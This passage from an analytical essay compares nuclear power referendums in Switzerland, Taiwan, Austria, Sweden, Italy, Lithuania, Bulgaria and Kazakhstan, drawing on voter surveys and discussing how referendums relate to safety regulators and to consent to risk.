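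The industry group Nuklearforum Schweiz answered in *Nuklearforum bedauert Rückweisung des Gegenvorschlags* (2026) that thinking about financing was pointless while the ban remained. Nobody will draw up a detailed budget for an illegal plant, but Parliament could still have decided whether the state would help to pay. By leaving this open, it has asked voters to permit new plants without knowing what they might owe.

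The case for lifting the ban rests mainly on electricity supply. Four reactors still produce about a third of Swiss electricity, and the two at Beznau are due to close by 2033. Business groups say Switzerland already cannot be sure of its supply. Nuklearforum Schweiz's *Nuklearforum begrüsst Zustimmung des Nationalrats zur Aufhebung des KKW-Neubauverbots* (2026) adds that demand is rising and the international situation is uncertain. The energy minister, Albert Rösti, also argued in parliament for keeping the nuclear option open to secure long-term supply, according to Euronews' *Switzerland heading towards referendum on construction of new nuclear plants* (2026).

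Opponents expect a new plant to take at least twenty years, so it would open in about 2047 at the earliest. By then Beznau will have been closed for about fourteen years, Gösgen will be 68 years old and Leibstadt 63. On this estimate, new reactors cannot prevent a shortage in the 2030s and would be late even to replace Gösgen and Leibstadt. They could still help in later decades, particularly in winter, when solar and hydroelectric plants produce less. The opponents' warning about uranium imports is weaker than their argument about timing, because fuel for several years is easy to store and the existing reactors need it too.

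The opponents also claim that voters have clearly chosen a renewable future three times, in 2017, 2023 and 2024. Only the first of these votes concerned nuclear plants. The climate act of 2023 set a net zero emissions target, which a country can pursue with or without reactors. The electricity act of 2024 promoted renewable energy but left the ban unchanged.

Polls suggest a close result. An online survey in September 2024 found 53 percent in favour of lifting the ban. In the spring of 2026 the research institute gfs.bern surveyed 1,015 voters, and 50 percent supported the law while 44 percent opposed it, according to SRF's *Atomkraft*. The margin of error on that six-point lead is also about six points. The electricity companies' association, which is campaigning for a yes vote, commissioned the survey, and the interviews took place before parliament had finished with the bill. The Swiss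 are much less divided over the existing plants, which 79 percent of those surveyed wanted to keep running for as long as they are considered safe.

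## Taiwan 2018 to 2025 and other votes where nuclear power won support

Voters sometimes support nuclear power. Taiwan has held four national votes on it since 2018, and supporters of nuclear power outnumbered opponents in three of them. In the latest, on 28 November 2026, 62 percent voted to abandon the government's policy of a "nuclear-free homeland". Yet Taiwan's last working reactor closed in May 2025, and none is likely to restart before 2028.

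Taiwan's two main parties have long disagreed about nuclear power. Governments of the Kuomintang, now in opposition, built three plants with six reactors in the 1970s and 1980s. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) has opposed nuclear power since it was founded in 1986, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026). After the DPP won power in 2016, it amended the Electricity Act to require all nuclear plants to stop operating by 2025.

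### The deadline of 2025

On 24 November 2018, voters repealed that deadline by 5.9 million votes to 4.0 million. The clause was removed from the law on 2 December, but the reactors continued to close.

Each reactor also had a 40-year operating licence. According to Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission (2025), the first expired on 5 December 2018, eleven days after the vote, and the last on 17 May 2025. No licence ran past the deadline, so repealing the deadline could keep reactors running longer only if the government also extended their licences.

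In January 2019 the economics minister ruled out extensions and restarts because of "subjective and objective conditions, as well as strong public objection", as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). The pro-nuclear side had won a national vote by almost 1.9 million votes two months earlier, though objections near the plants may well have been strong. Taiwan's government did only what the repeal legally required, whereas Italian governments had gone much further in 1987 than repealing the clauses voters rejected.

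### The unfinished fourth plant

The next vote concerned Lungmen, a fourth plant at Gongliao on the north-east coast. People there had opposed it since before construction began in 1999. In a local vote in 1994, 96 percent voted against the plant on a turnout of 58 percent, according to the public broadcaster PTS (2026). Taiwan had no referendum law at the time, so the result had no legal force. The government mothballed the plant in 2015, before it had run.

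On 18 December 2021, 4.26 million people voted against bringing Lungmen into operation and 3.81 million voted for it. The yes votes came from 19 percent of the electorate, short of the 25 percent also required for the proposal to pass. The state utility, Taipower, finished shipping the plant's unused fuel out of Taiwan that year.

Taiwan's 2018 and 2021 results are weak evidence that voters turned against nuclear power. The yes side lost 2.1 million votes, but the no side gained only about 250,000, and turnout fell from 55 to 41 percent. The questions also differed. Someone could want to keep using reactors that had run for decades and still not want to finish a plant that had stood idle for years. Swiss voters had similarly been more willing to keep old plants than to allow new ones.

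### A yes on condition

The vote of 23 August 2025 was about Maanshan, a two-reactor plant near Taiwan's southern tip. Its second reactor had shut down in May. The ballot asked whether voters agreed to keep the plant running "once the competent authority has confirmed that there are no safety concerns", as translated in Focus Taiwan's *Referendum on extending No. 3 nuclear power plant operation defeated* (2025). The competent authority was the Nuclear Safety Commission.

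Under this condition, voters would first decide whether they accepted the plant if it was safe, and the regulator would then decide whether it was safe. A restart would need approval from both. The Austrian People's Party had proposed a similar order in 1978, while in Switzerland the regulator reviews a new plant's site before any referendum.

The condition added no legal protection. Under a law amended in May 2025, the regulator can renew an expired licence only after confirming that the plant raises no safety concern (Nuclear Safety Commission presentation, 2026). Maanshan would therefore have needed that approval even if voters had said yes to a question without the condition.

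It probably did affect how people voted. Someone unsure about the plant's safety could vote yes and leave that judgment to the regulator. A no voter opposed the plant even if the regulator approved it, perhaps because they did not accept the residual risk, did not trust the regulator or worried about the waste. The question therefore came closer than Austria's to measuring acceptability alone.

Taken literally, "no safety concerns" is too strong, as was Sweden's demand for "totally safe" waste storage. If both reactors ran for the 20 extra years the law now allows, they would complete 40 more reactor-years. At Rasmussen's median estimate, the chance of at least one core melt in that time is about 0.2 percent, and at the upper end of his later range about 2 percent. Neither figure accounts for local hazards such as the active Hengchun fault, which runs close to Maanshan.

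The main weakness of voting first is that people must approve a safety finding before they can read it. When Taiwan voted in August 2025, the rules for making that finding were also unfinished. The regulator had published a draft three weeks earlier, on 1 August, and was taking comments for two months (Taipei Times, 2025). If inspectors later discovered a serious earthquake hazard and the regulator judged it tolerable, voters would have no further say unless someone organised another referendum. But a no vote would avoid inspections that take one and a half to two years.

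### Three to one, and not enough

The yes side won by 4,341,432 votes to 1,511,693, or 74 percent to 26. But it needed 5,000,523 yes votes, a quarter of the electorate, and fell short by about 659,000. Turnout was 29.5 percent. With the same split, the measure would have passed if 34 percent of the electorate had cast valid votes.

*Analyzing the Narratives Behind Taiwan's Third Nuclear Power Plant Referendum*, by Li, Ho and Chen, attributes the low turnout to voter fatigue, since a major recall election for members of parliament had taken place less than a month before. The quorum rule also mattered. Taiwan's quorum counts only yes votes, whereas Italy's counts everyone who takes part, so a no vote in Taiwan can never help a proposal pass. But opponents who expected the yes side to fall short had little reason to vote, and many probably stayed at home. The 74 percent yes vote is therefore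 a poor measure of support for nuclear power in the whole population.

### A restart without a mandate

Failing the quorum did not prohibit a restart, and the government began to prepare one. After the vote, President Lai Ching-te of the DPP said that Taiwan might reconsider nuclear power if it proved safe (Dalton, 2025, *Majority Vote For Restart Of Taiwan Reactor*). In November 2025 the economics ministry approved a Taipower study that found Maanshan and a second plant, Kuosheng, could run again. The oldest plant, Chinshan, could not, partly because workers had already dismantled important equipment.

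Taipower submitted its restart plan for Maanshan on 27 March 2026 (Taipower, 2026). The plan covers the equipment, staff, retraining and time needed to return the plant from decommissioning to working order. A month later the regulator held a public meeting with local officials, residents and civic groups in Hengchun, the nearest town, and it approved the plan on 24 September.

This approval left the question of safety open. Taipower must still assess the plant's ageing, radiation issues and earthquake resistance, and the regulator must check the results on site before it decides on the licence, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026). The economics minister has said Maanshan could restart in 2028 at the earliest. Kuosheng is further behind because its reactors still hold more than a thousand used fuel assemblies, and Taipower must remove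 some before inspectors can look inside. By mid-November it had moved 174 used assemblies into the plant's new dry store but still had to take fuel out of the reactors, according to the news site 愛傳媒's *743萬票挺廢非核家園！* (2026).

So a party founded in opposition to nuclear power has begun to carry out the failed proposal. The regulator has kept the role that the ballot question gave it. Its report to parliament describes the same division of labour, with the economics ministry responsible for energy policy and the commission checking that plants meet the safety rules.

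### The vote of November 2026

The Kuomintang and a smaller ally, which together control parliament, called another referendum for 28 November 2026. The new question left out the safety condition and named no plant. It asked whether voters supported using nuclear power "to revitalise the economy" and therefore abolishing the nuclear-free homeland policy. An earlier draft had also promised public health, stable and cheap electricity, stronger defence and support for the artificial intelligence industry. Even the shorter version mentioned a benefit of nuclear power but none of its risks, so it was a worse question than the one in 2025.

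The proposal passed easily. The table compares the four votes, using figures from PTS and Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026).

| Vote | Yes (millions) | No (millions) | Yes share of valid votes | Yes share of electorate | Same day as local elections | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, repeal the 2025 deadline | 5.90 | 4.01 | 59.5% | 29.8% | Yes | Passed |
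| 2021, operate Lungmen | 3.81 | 4.26 | 47.2% | 19.2% | No | Rejected |
| 2025, restart Maanshan if safe | 4.34 | 1.51 | 74.2% | 21.7% | No | Missed the quorum |
| 2026, end the nuclear-free policy | 7.43 | 4.56 | 62.0% | 37.2% | Yes | Passed |

Both proposals that passed were voted on the same day as nationwide local elections. In 2021 voters had narrowly rejected a proposal to hold referendums alongside elections whenever the dates allowed, but in 2025 parliament made this possible again. Turnout in 2026 was 62.8 percent, more than double that of 2025. The yes vote rose by 71 percent and the no vote tripled, which supports the suspicion that many opponents had not voted in 2025.

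High turnout did not mean that people had thought much about the question. In *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Wei-hao Huang, a political scientist at National Sun Yat-sen University, said the subject was almost absent from the campaign. Huang thought the Kuomintang had used the referendum to bring out its supporters for the local elections. The 2026 result is still the best available measure of Taiwanese opinion because many more people took part, but it may partly reflect party loyalty.

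PTS found that the no side won only in Gongliao, which has the unfinished Lungmen plant, and on Lanyu, an island that stores low-level nuclear waste, where the margin was 13 votes. In Austria and Switzerland, by contrast, the regions with the plants had been relatively favourable to nuclear power.

Voters have now rejected the policy that survived their 2018 vote to delete a legal clause, but a clause in another law, the Environmental Basic Act, still commits the government to a nuclear-free homeland. Lin (2026), in *核電公投通過後呢？*, explains that a vote to repeal a law takes effect automatically, whereas a vote on a policy obliges the president or the responsible authorities to take the measures needed to carry it out. The government may not adopt a contrary policy for two years. Maanshan still needs its licence, and the law sets no date for a restart.

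The cabinet said it respected the result but repeated its three conditions for nuclear power: assured safety, a solution for the waste and "social consensus". The regulator can rule on safety, and a government can at least say what would count as a solution for the waste. Requiring social consensus is harder to defend after a referendum. If 62 percent on a high turnout is not enough, the government should say what would be. Otherwise it can put off a restart indefinitely, much as it did in 2019.

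### Lithuania, Bulgaria and Kazakhstan

Lithuania voted on 14 October 2012, the same day as a parliamentary election. The government wanted the Japanese company Hitachi to build a reactor at Visaginas, beside the closed Ignalina plant. About 65 percent of valid votes were against, on a turnout of 53 percent. The referendum was advisory, and in 2014 the main parties agreed to revive the project, but the government shelved it in 2016, mainly because of its cost. The vote was a reasonable test of opinion because the question was plain, the campaign was free and over half the electorate took part. It is hard to say how much the result contributed to the decision to shelve the project.

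Four years earlier, about nine in ten Lithuanian voters had supported keeping Ignalina running, although its reactors were of the Chernobyl type. Turnout fell just short of the required 50 percent, and when Lithuania joined the European Union it had promised to close the plant anyway. Some who voted to keep the old reactor presumably voted against a modern one in 2012, which is hard to explain by reactor safety alone.

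In Bulgaria, the Socialists collected signatures for a referendum after Boyko Borisov's government cancelled a nuclear plant at Belene in 2012. Their question named Belene, but parliament removed the name and asked only about building a new nuclear plant. On 27 January 2013 about 61 percent voted yes, on a turnout of just over 20 percent. The result would have bound parliament only if turnout had matched the previous parliamentary election, which was about 60 percent. Turnout above 20 percent required parliament to consider the proposal, and a month later parliament confirmed Belene's cancellation.

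Only about 12 percent of the Bulgarian electorate had voted yes, little more than half the share that did so in Taiwan's failed 2025 referendum. The question's vague wording weakened the result further. Borisov's government preferred another reactor at the Kozloduy plant, so a yes voter might have agreed with either the government or the Socialists. Parliament could reasonably treat the result as a request to reconsider, but not as an instruction to build.

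Of these votes, Kazakhstan's on 6 October 2024 recorded the strongest support for nuclear power. By the official count, 71 percent of voters approved a nuclear plant and turnout was 64 percent, so about 45 percent of the electorate voted yes, a larger share than in any of Taiwan's votes. The vote was a plebiscite, since President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev had called it and urged people to approve the plant. The authorities refused permission for protest rallies, police detained activists before polling day, and no party in parliament opposed the project.

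Many Kazakhs may sincerely have wanted the plant, since the country was short of electricity. Others had reason to be cautious, because the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons there for forty years. But when the police detain people for opposing a project, voters hear fewer of the arguments against it, and a large majority is much weaker evidence of what they would have decided after an open debate. Voters also had no say in who would build the plant, a sensitive matter because one bidder was Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company. The government chose Rosatom in June 2025 without another vote.

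## What voters were judging: reactor risk, parties or energy supply

Referendum results don't show why people voted as they did, so the evidence on motives comes mostly from surveys. Researchers have used it to support two explanations, both complicated by worries about electricity supply. One is that voters knew little about reactors and followed parties they trusted. The other is that voters held settled views about nuclear risk, and parties had to adapt to them.

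### Scoring beliefs in Austria

In the 1970s the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre near Vienna, and the IAEA jointly studied how people judge technological risks. Their researchers surveyed 224 Austrians more than a year before the Zwentendorf vote. *A Comparative Study of Public Beliefs About Five Energy Systems* (Thomas, Maurer and colleagues, 1980) reports that the sample covered different ages, levels of education and places but was not meant to represent the population. The respondents were 141 men and 83 women, and more than half lived in Vienna.

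People rated five energy sources on a scale from −15 to +15. Hydropower averaged 10.7, solar 10.5, coal 6.1, oil 5.4 and nuclear 0.4. Only nuclear power divided people sharply, with clusters at both ends of the scale. The 50 people most opposed to it liked all the other sources, including coal, so they were not against power stations in general.

To find out what lay behind these ratings, the researchers used a method that Otway and Fishbein (1977), in *Public Attitudes and Decision Making*, describe. They listed 39 possible effects or features of nuclear power, such as a higher standard of living or polluted air. For each one, a person gave two scores from −3 to +3: *b* for how likely nuclear power was to have that effect, and *e* for how good or bad the effect would be. The person's attitude is then the sum of the products:

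*A* = *b*₁*e*₁ + *b*₂*e*₂ + … + *b*₃₉*e*₃₉

Someone who thinks nuclear power is very likely (+3) to raise the standard of living, and considers that good (+2), adds 6 points to their score. Someone who is certain that it will not pollute the air (−3), and considers air pollution very bad (−3), adds 9. The score therefore separates what people believe about nuclear power from what they value. It correlated at 0.66 with people's direct ratings of nuclear power, so it accounts for a little under half of the variation in those ratings.

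The beliefs fell into four groups. Thomas, Swaton and colleagues (1980), in *Nuclear Energy*, used five statements from each group to compare the 48 people most favourable to nuclear power with the 47 most opposed. Each group of beliefs could contribute between −225 and +225 points to the total. The scores for psychological risks below are the totals minus the other three scores.

| Group of beliefs | Example | 48 most favourable | 47 most opposed | Gap |
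|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological risks | Exposes me to risk without my consent | −38 | −163 | 125 |
| Economic and technical benefits | Raises the standard of living | 81 | 2 | 79 |
| Environmental and physical risks | Pollutes the air | 44 | −35 | 79 |
| Social and political risks | Makes us depend on small groups of experts | −35 | −80 | 45 |
| Total | | 52 | −276 | 328 |

Psychological risks account for 38 percent of the gap between supporters and opponents, more than any other category. Both sides considered these risks very bad, with average scores of −10.3 for supporters and −11.9 for opponents on a scale from −15 to +15. They differed much more on whether nuclear power involved these risks, where supporters scored 3.7 and opponents 13.5. The two sides therefore disagreed more about what nuclear power would do than about values.

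"Psychological" is a misleading name for these beliefs. The five statements concerned consent, risks beyond a person's control, accidents that affect many people at once, a threat to mankind, and whether nuclear power is risky. Otway and Fishbein chose the label because two risks with the same expected harm can differ in how many people one accident affects and in whether those people consented. But these are reasonable grounds for judging a risk unacceptable. Austrians also had some reason to say they had not consented, since the law gave people near Zwentendorf no standing in the licensing procedure.

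The answers do not measure how dangerous people thought a reactor was. Someone who ticked "likely" for accidents affecting many people may have expected such an accident soon or only thought it possible. People who already disliked nuclear power may also have called every bad effect likely, in which case their attitude shaped their beliefs about its effects.

Supporters and opponents both thought nuclear power was likely to meet energy needs in the years ahead, though supporters were surer. A person could therefore accept the government's argument about electricity and still oppose the plant.

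An earlier trial of the method in the United States produced a different pattern. Its 30 participants worked with a university energy institute, and half had extensive nuclear experience. The ten participants most favourable to nuclear power and the ten least favourable largely agreed on its risks but disagreed on whether it brought benefits. The groups were small, but the contrast suggests that people with technical experience may argue about something different from what worries the public.

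### What officials misunderstood

In late 1977 and early 1978, the project gave the questionnaire to 40 senior civil servants responsible for energy, nearly all of those at the ministry. Their attitudes averaged 31 on a scale from −900 to +900, compared with −98 for the public sample. Most of the difference came from the psychological risks, which the officials barely associated with nuclear power.

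About five weeks later, 35 of them filled in the questionnaire again, this time answering as an average citizen with no special knowledge of energy. Seventeen played a supporter of nuclear power and 18 an opponent. Those playing opponents scored −259, close to the real opponents' −276, while those playing supporters scored 164, more than three times the real supporters' 52.

The officials' main mistake was to assume that people who favoured nuclear power did not believe in its psychological risks. They estimated the supporters' score for those beliefs at −1.7, but the actual score was 3.7. Even the 48 most favourable people in the sample tended to think that nuclear power exposed them to dangers they had not agreed to and could not control. They supported it anyway, so they had judged a risk acceptable without denying it.

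The officials also underestimated these fears among opponents, but that result is less certain because they had been told not to play extremists, and their answers were compared with those of the 47 most hostile people. The error shrank when Thomas and colleagues used milder opponents for the comparison, though it grew when they used milder supporters.

The government had made a similar mistake in its public debates of 1976 and 1977, when it assumed that explanation would reduce opposition. Better information about accident probabilities might have changed some minds, but it could not give people the control, or the chance to consent, that they thought they lacked.

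### Party and plant in the Austrian vote

The belief surveys did not measure party loyalty or record how respondents voted. Pelinka saw the referendum campaign as indirectly a contest between government and opposition, but he also points out that the trade unions and employers' associations backed the government. Voters thus rejected the advice of Austria's largest party and its most powerful interest groups. Pelinka concludes that voting had become less predictable, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply followed the cues they received.

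Kreisky's Socialists won their best result since the war in the parliamentary election of May 1979, six months after losing the referendum. Such a quick recovery would be surprising if people had voted no mainly to punish Kreisky. Many voters probably judged the reactor separately from the government, especially once parliament had banned nuclear power and Kreisky had removed the issue from the campaign. *The Austrian nuclear power referendum and its influence* (Gehmacher and Plasser, 1980), a study for the polling company GfK, used political surveys to examine opinion before the referendum and the issue's influence on the election.

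Party still mattered at the margin, because the no side won by fewer than 30,000 votes. Even if most Austrians were judging the reactor, about 15,000 People's Party supporters voting no to embarrass Kreisky, when they would otherwise have voted yes, would have been enough to change the result.

### Sweden and Italy: results against party strength

The University of Gothenburg's *Referendum study 1980* was designed to follow voters through Sweden's referendum campaign. It questioned people by telephone from 21 January to 10 February, interviewed them again from 25 February to 16 March, and sent them a questionnaire after the vote. Most questions were about nuclear power and other energy sources, but many came from ordinary election studies. Repeated interviews can show whether people changed their view of reactors to match their party or kept it against the party's advice.

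As a rougher test, the table compares each option's share of the vote with the share its supporting parties won in the September 1979 parliamentary election.

| Option | Supporting parties | Parties' share in 1979 | Option's share in 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conservatives | 20% | 18.9% |
| 2 | Social Democrats, Liberals | 54% | 39.1% |
| 3 | Centre Party, Communists, Christian Democrats | 25% | 38.7% |

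Option 3, which would have closed every reactor within ten years, received about 480,000 more votes than the parties that backed it had won in the 1979 election six months earlier, although turnout was much lower. At least a quarter of its voters had therefore not voted for those parties. Some may not have voted at all in 1979, but many must have been Social Democrats or Liberals who disagreed with their party about reactors.

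The choice between Options 1 and 2 looks more like party loyalty, because the two differed mainly on public ownership, a traditional dispute between the Conservatives and the Social Democrats. Swedes could have relied on their own convictions about how fast to close reactors and followed their party when choosing between the two versions of the slower plan.

The same comparison for Italy in 2011 suggests that the yes vote extended well beyond opposition supporters. In the 2008 election, Berlusconi's coalition won about 17 million of the 36.5 million valid votes, and all other parties together won about 19.5 million. In 2011, 25.6 million people voted yes, against nuclear power. Even allowing for Italians abroad, more than five million of these yes voters must have either supported Berlusconi's coalition in 2008 or not voted then.

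Italian voters' motives in 2011 are hard to establish because all four questions on the ballot, including those on water and on ministers' criminal trials, won at least 94 percent support. Fear after Fukushima would explain the nuclear result, but so would a general wish to defeat the government. The 1987 referendums are more informative because support differed clearly among the nuclear questions.

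### The reasons Swiss voters gave

In a Swiss post-vote survey in 1990, four years after Chernobyl, 64 percent of voters in their twenties and 57 percent of those in their thirties said they had supported the exit initiative, according to Ackermann and colleagues. By 2003, the only age group in which a majority still supported an exit was people in their forties, most of whom had been in their twenties or thirties in 1990. This fits the idea that people formed lasting views around the time of Chernobyl, though separate surveys cannot show whether the same individuals kept their opinions.

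Politics had also become more important by 2003, when the opponents of nuclear power no longer won votes well beyond the left and the Greens, as they had in 1990. The two sides still disagreed mainly about safety. Supporters of the 2003 initiatives feared the reactors, while opponents of the initiatives considered the reactors safe and necessary and worried that abandoning nuclear power would raise electricity prices.

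The surveys for 2016 and 2017 are more detailed. *VOTO-Studie zur eidgenössischen Volksabstimmung vom 27. November 2016* (Lutz and Lebert 2017) covers the vote on closing reactors after 45 years. It draws on telephone interviews with 1,578 eligible voters, of whom 1,062 had voted. People first gave their reasons in their own words. Among yes voters, 58 percent mentioned safety or a general objection to nuclear power, and 24 percent mentioned the unsolved problem of waste. Among no voters, 70 percent said the timetable was too short or the alternatives were not ready, and 42 percent mentioned the electricity supply. Only 15 percent mentioned costs or jobs.

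The interviewers then read out arguments and asked whether people agreed.

| Argument | Yes voters who agreed | No voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A fast exit makes the country safer | 85% | 25% |
| A fast exit puts the electricity supply at risk | 20% | 81% |
| The timetable is unrealistic | 26% | 82% |
| Nuclear power helps the climate because coal would replace it | 21% | 66% |

Opinions on safety and supply divided the two sides almost equally, with gaps of 60 and 61 points. The two questions are largely separate, since an old reactor can be both dangerous and hard to replace. The close match therefore suggests that many people decided for one main reason and then accepted the rest of their side's case, though the survey cannot show which reason came first.

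Voters did not simply repeat the campaigns' arguments, however. Many yes voters mentioned waste, although it had hardly featured in the campaign. Opponents warned heavily about electricity from coal late in the campaign, but only 8 percent of no voters brought up such "dirty" alternatives themselves.

Seventy-six percent of voters wanted a Switzerland without nuclear power, including 63 percent of those who had just voted no. Most people who voted against a closing date were therefore not expressing confidence in reactors. These figures imply that about 45 percent of the people who wanted an end to nuclear power voted against the initiative.

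### Testing the influence of parties

Six months later the Swiss voted on the Energy Act, which banned new plants but set no closing dates. Two parties changed their advice between the votes, so comparing the votes can test for an effect of party cues. *VOTO-Studie zur eidgenössischen Volksabstimmung vom 21. Mai 2017* (Tresch, Lebert and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 1,518 people, including 982 voters. The table compares the two surveys.

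| Voters close to | Party's advice, 2016 and 2017 | Yes, 2016 | Yes, 2017 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | Yes, yes | 98% | 94% | −4 |
| Social Democrats | Yes, yes | 79% | 86% | +7 |
| Green Liberals | Yes, yes | 71% | 84% | +13 |
| Christian Democrats | No, yes | 39% | 63% | +24 |
| Radical-Liberals | No, yes | 18% | 47% | +29 |
| People's Party | No, no | 20% | 16% | −4 |
| No party | None | 42% | 63% | +21 |

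Christian Democrats and Radical-Liberals moved from no to yes, as their parties did, but people close to no party moved almost as far. The margins of error are between six and ten points for each of these groups in each survey, so the differences between their changes could be chance. Most of the movement probably came from the change in the proposal rather than from party loyalty, because the new law dropped the timetable that so many had disliked.

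People's Party voters provide better evidence for party influence. In 2016, more than 60 percent of them had said they wanted a Switzerland without nuclear power. Their party was the only large one to oppose the 2017 law, and their yes vote did not rise. If it had risen as much as it did among people without a party, about 41 percent of them would have voted yes, rather than 16 percent. Still, they may have shared the party's dislike of subsidies before it campaigned against the law. People choose parties partly because they agree with them, so a survey after the vote cannot separate the party's influence from views its voters already held.

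The government had also changed its advice from no to yes, and people without a party may have listened to it. In 2017 only 18 percent of voters with little trust in the government supported the law, compared with 71 percent of those with very high trust. In 2016 trust had made little difference. Only 10 percent of yes voters and 11 percent of no voters in 2017 said their main reason was a recommendation from the government, a party or acquaintances. That probably understates the influence of recommendations, because people like to think they made up their own minds.

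A person's general view of nuclear power predicted the 2017 vote about as well as party did. On a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, preferring a country with or without nuclear power scored 0.49 and party scored 0.45. The two overlap, so the figures cannot be added together and do not show which caused the vote.

The two readings explain the results better together, because views of nuclear power limited what parties could ask for, and parties influenced how people judged timing and cost. In three countries, parties adjusted their positions to voters they could not easily persuade. In 2016, the Swiss parties opposed to the initiative campaigned on its timetable, which suited their own supporters, most of whom wanted no reactors in the long run. Swedish Conservatives had likewise endorsed a phase-out in 1980. In Vorarlberg, where opposition to nuclear power was already strong,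 even the Socialists broke with Kreisky.

### What voters knew

The surveys of 1979 and 1990 showed that Swiss voters sometimes misunderstood the question. In 2003, according to Ackermann and colleagues, nearly a third of those who rejected MoratoriumPlus could give no reason for their vote. Such confusion could decide a vote as close as the one in 1979, but it mattered less in 2003, when the initiative lost by almost 17 points.

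The later surveys look more reassuring. In 2016, 88 percent of voters said the initiative was easy to understand, and 63 percent had known from the start how they would vote. The Energy Act was harder, and a third of voters said they had struggled to form an opinion on it. More than 40 percent of Radical-Liberal and People's Party supporters, whose side of politics was split, reported this difficulty, compared with 18 percent of Social Democrats. Confusing signals from parties seem to have made the decision harder, which suggests that many voters use those signals.

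Both surveys also scored how well informed voters were, from 0 to 3, and the average was 2.6 each time. Voters earned one point for naming the subject of the vote and two for giving any reason related to its content, so someone who said the vote was about nuclear power and that reactors are dangerous got full marks. The score shows that most voters knew what they were voting on, but it does not measure whether they knew how the regulator supervised old reactors or how likely an accident was.

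In 2016, 87 percent of voters used the government's information booklet, and they relied on it more heavily than on any other source. Among non-voters, 20 percent said the question was too complicated, and 24 percent could not decide. The electorate as a whole was therefore probably less well informed than the people who voted.

None of the arguments that these two surveys put to Swiss voters included a probability. A voter could agree that a fast exit would make the country safer whether they thought a core melt during a reactor's life had a 1 percent chance or was almost certain.

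## How votes and safety regulators shared the decision

A safety regulator decides whether a reactor meets the legal requirements, but voters in a referendum choose whether the country will have it. For eleven votes, the table shows which decision came first, what the vote was about, how voters treated the safety finding, and how long the result lasted.

| Vote | Safety finding at the time | Subject | How voters treated the finding | Legal force | What happened later |
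|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria 1978 | Construction permits, no known operating licence | One plant | Decided before it was complete | Binding | Parliament widened it into a general ban |
| Sweden 1980 | Two new official inquiries | Six or twelve reactors | Majority chose plans with twelve | Advisory | Twelve reactors ran; parliament set a closing date, then dropped it |
| Italy 1987 | Plants licensed, special checks on two unfinished | Three clauses of law | Ballot did not raise it | Binding | Governments closed every plant |
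| Switzerland 1990, moratorium | Site permits for two possible plants | New plants | Ruled out licences whatever a review might find | Binding | Kept until it expired in 2000 |
| Italy 2011 | None | Clauses allowing new plants | Nothing to follow or overrule | Binding | Parliament reversed it in 2026 |
| Switzerland 2016 | Regulator let the reactors run | Existing and new plants | Left closing dates to the regulator | Binding | Kept |
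| Switzerland 2017 | Three sites found suitable in 2010 | New plants, within a wider energy act | Ruled out licences whatever a review might find | Binding | Parliament voted to lift the ban; voters decide in 2027 |
| Taiwan 2018 | Licences close to expiry | One clause, the 2025 deadline | Ballot did not raise it | Binding | Government let the licences expire |
| Kazakhstan 2024 | None; no builder chosen | One plant | Approved the plant in advance | Binding plebiscite | Government chose Rosatom |
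| Taiwan 2025 | Rules for the review still in draft | One plant | Made consent depend on it | Missed the quorum | Government prepared a restart anyway |
| Taiwan 2026 | Review of one plant unfinished | National policy | Ballot did not raise it | Obliges the government to act | Open |

### Two vetoes

In Sweden in 1980 and Switzerland in 2016, voters came closest to having an official safety finding on the reactors they were voting on, and both times a majority let the reactors run. This is weak evidence that safety findings reassure people, partly because the reactors were already built or largely built, and the Swiss have never voted to close one.

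None of these votes stopped a reactor that had a regulator's final clearance to run. Politicians did close licensed plants in Italy and at Barsebäck in Sweden, without citing a safety finding against them. The fear that uninformed people will overrule engineers applies more to these politicians than to the voters.

A no vote could keep a reactor shut whatever the regulator found, but the regulator could still refuse a licence after a yes vote. A referendum can therefore block an acceptable plant. It can lead the regulator to license an unacceptable one only if a large yes vote makes the regulator reluctant to refuse.

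Whether a referendum was legally binding did not reliably predict its effect. Sweden's advisory vote led the government to let four reactors load fuel within weeks, while Taiwan's binding vote of 2018 kept no reactors open. The effect depended more on whether the result required anyone to act. A vote against new plants can take effect without any action, and Austria's has lasted 48 years. Closing a running plant or reopening an old one requires work by ministers, owners and regulators, who can delay. Italy and Lithuania are exceptions to this pattern. After Italy's 1987 vote, governments closed plants even though no ballot measure required it, and Lithuania's main parties revived a rejected project within two years.

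The countries also differ in who decides that an old result no longer counts. In Sweden parliament decided, and in Italy the Constitutional Court sets the limits. The Swiss energy ministry (UVEK) argued for reopening the 2017 decision in *Indirekter Gegenvorschlag (Änderung des Kernenergiegesetzes) zur Volksinitiative «Jederzeit Strom für alle»* (2024), citing the war in Ukraine, doubts that renewable energy would grow fast enough, and a net zero target that rules out new gas plants as a regular source. It also noted that total electricity use had risen by 7.1 percent since 2000 because the population had grown by almost 24 percent, even though each person used 13.5 percent less.

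These reasons concern supply and climate, not reactor safety. If voters rejected nuclear power because of its risk, the ministry has shown that refusing it now has greater drawbacks, but not that the risk has fallen. Those drawbacks are still a fair reason to ask voters again, and the Swiss, unlike the Swedes and Italians, will make the final decision on the reversal.

### Consent and the people near the plant

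One argument for voting on reactors is that exposing people to a risk requires a justification even if no accident follows, that their consent provides one, and that a large group gives consent by voting. In *Risk and Rationality* (1991), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argues that the people exposed to a hazard should have a real say in whether it is acceptable.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, which others may override only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. But he does not think a group can consent as a patient does. In *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006), he points out that each patient can refuse a treatment, whereas one person cannot have a veto over a large engineering project.

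If 15,000 opponents of Austria's Zwentendorf nuclear plant had voted the other way, almost 1.6 million people who had rejected the risk would have had to live with it. The best defence of such an outcome is that somebody must decide, and a vote at least gives each voter an equal say. That makes the decision fair, but it does not mean that the losers consented to the risk.

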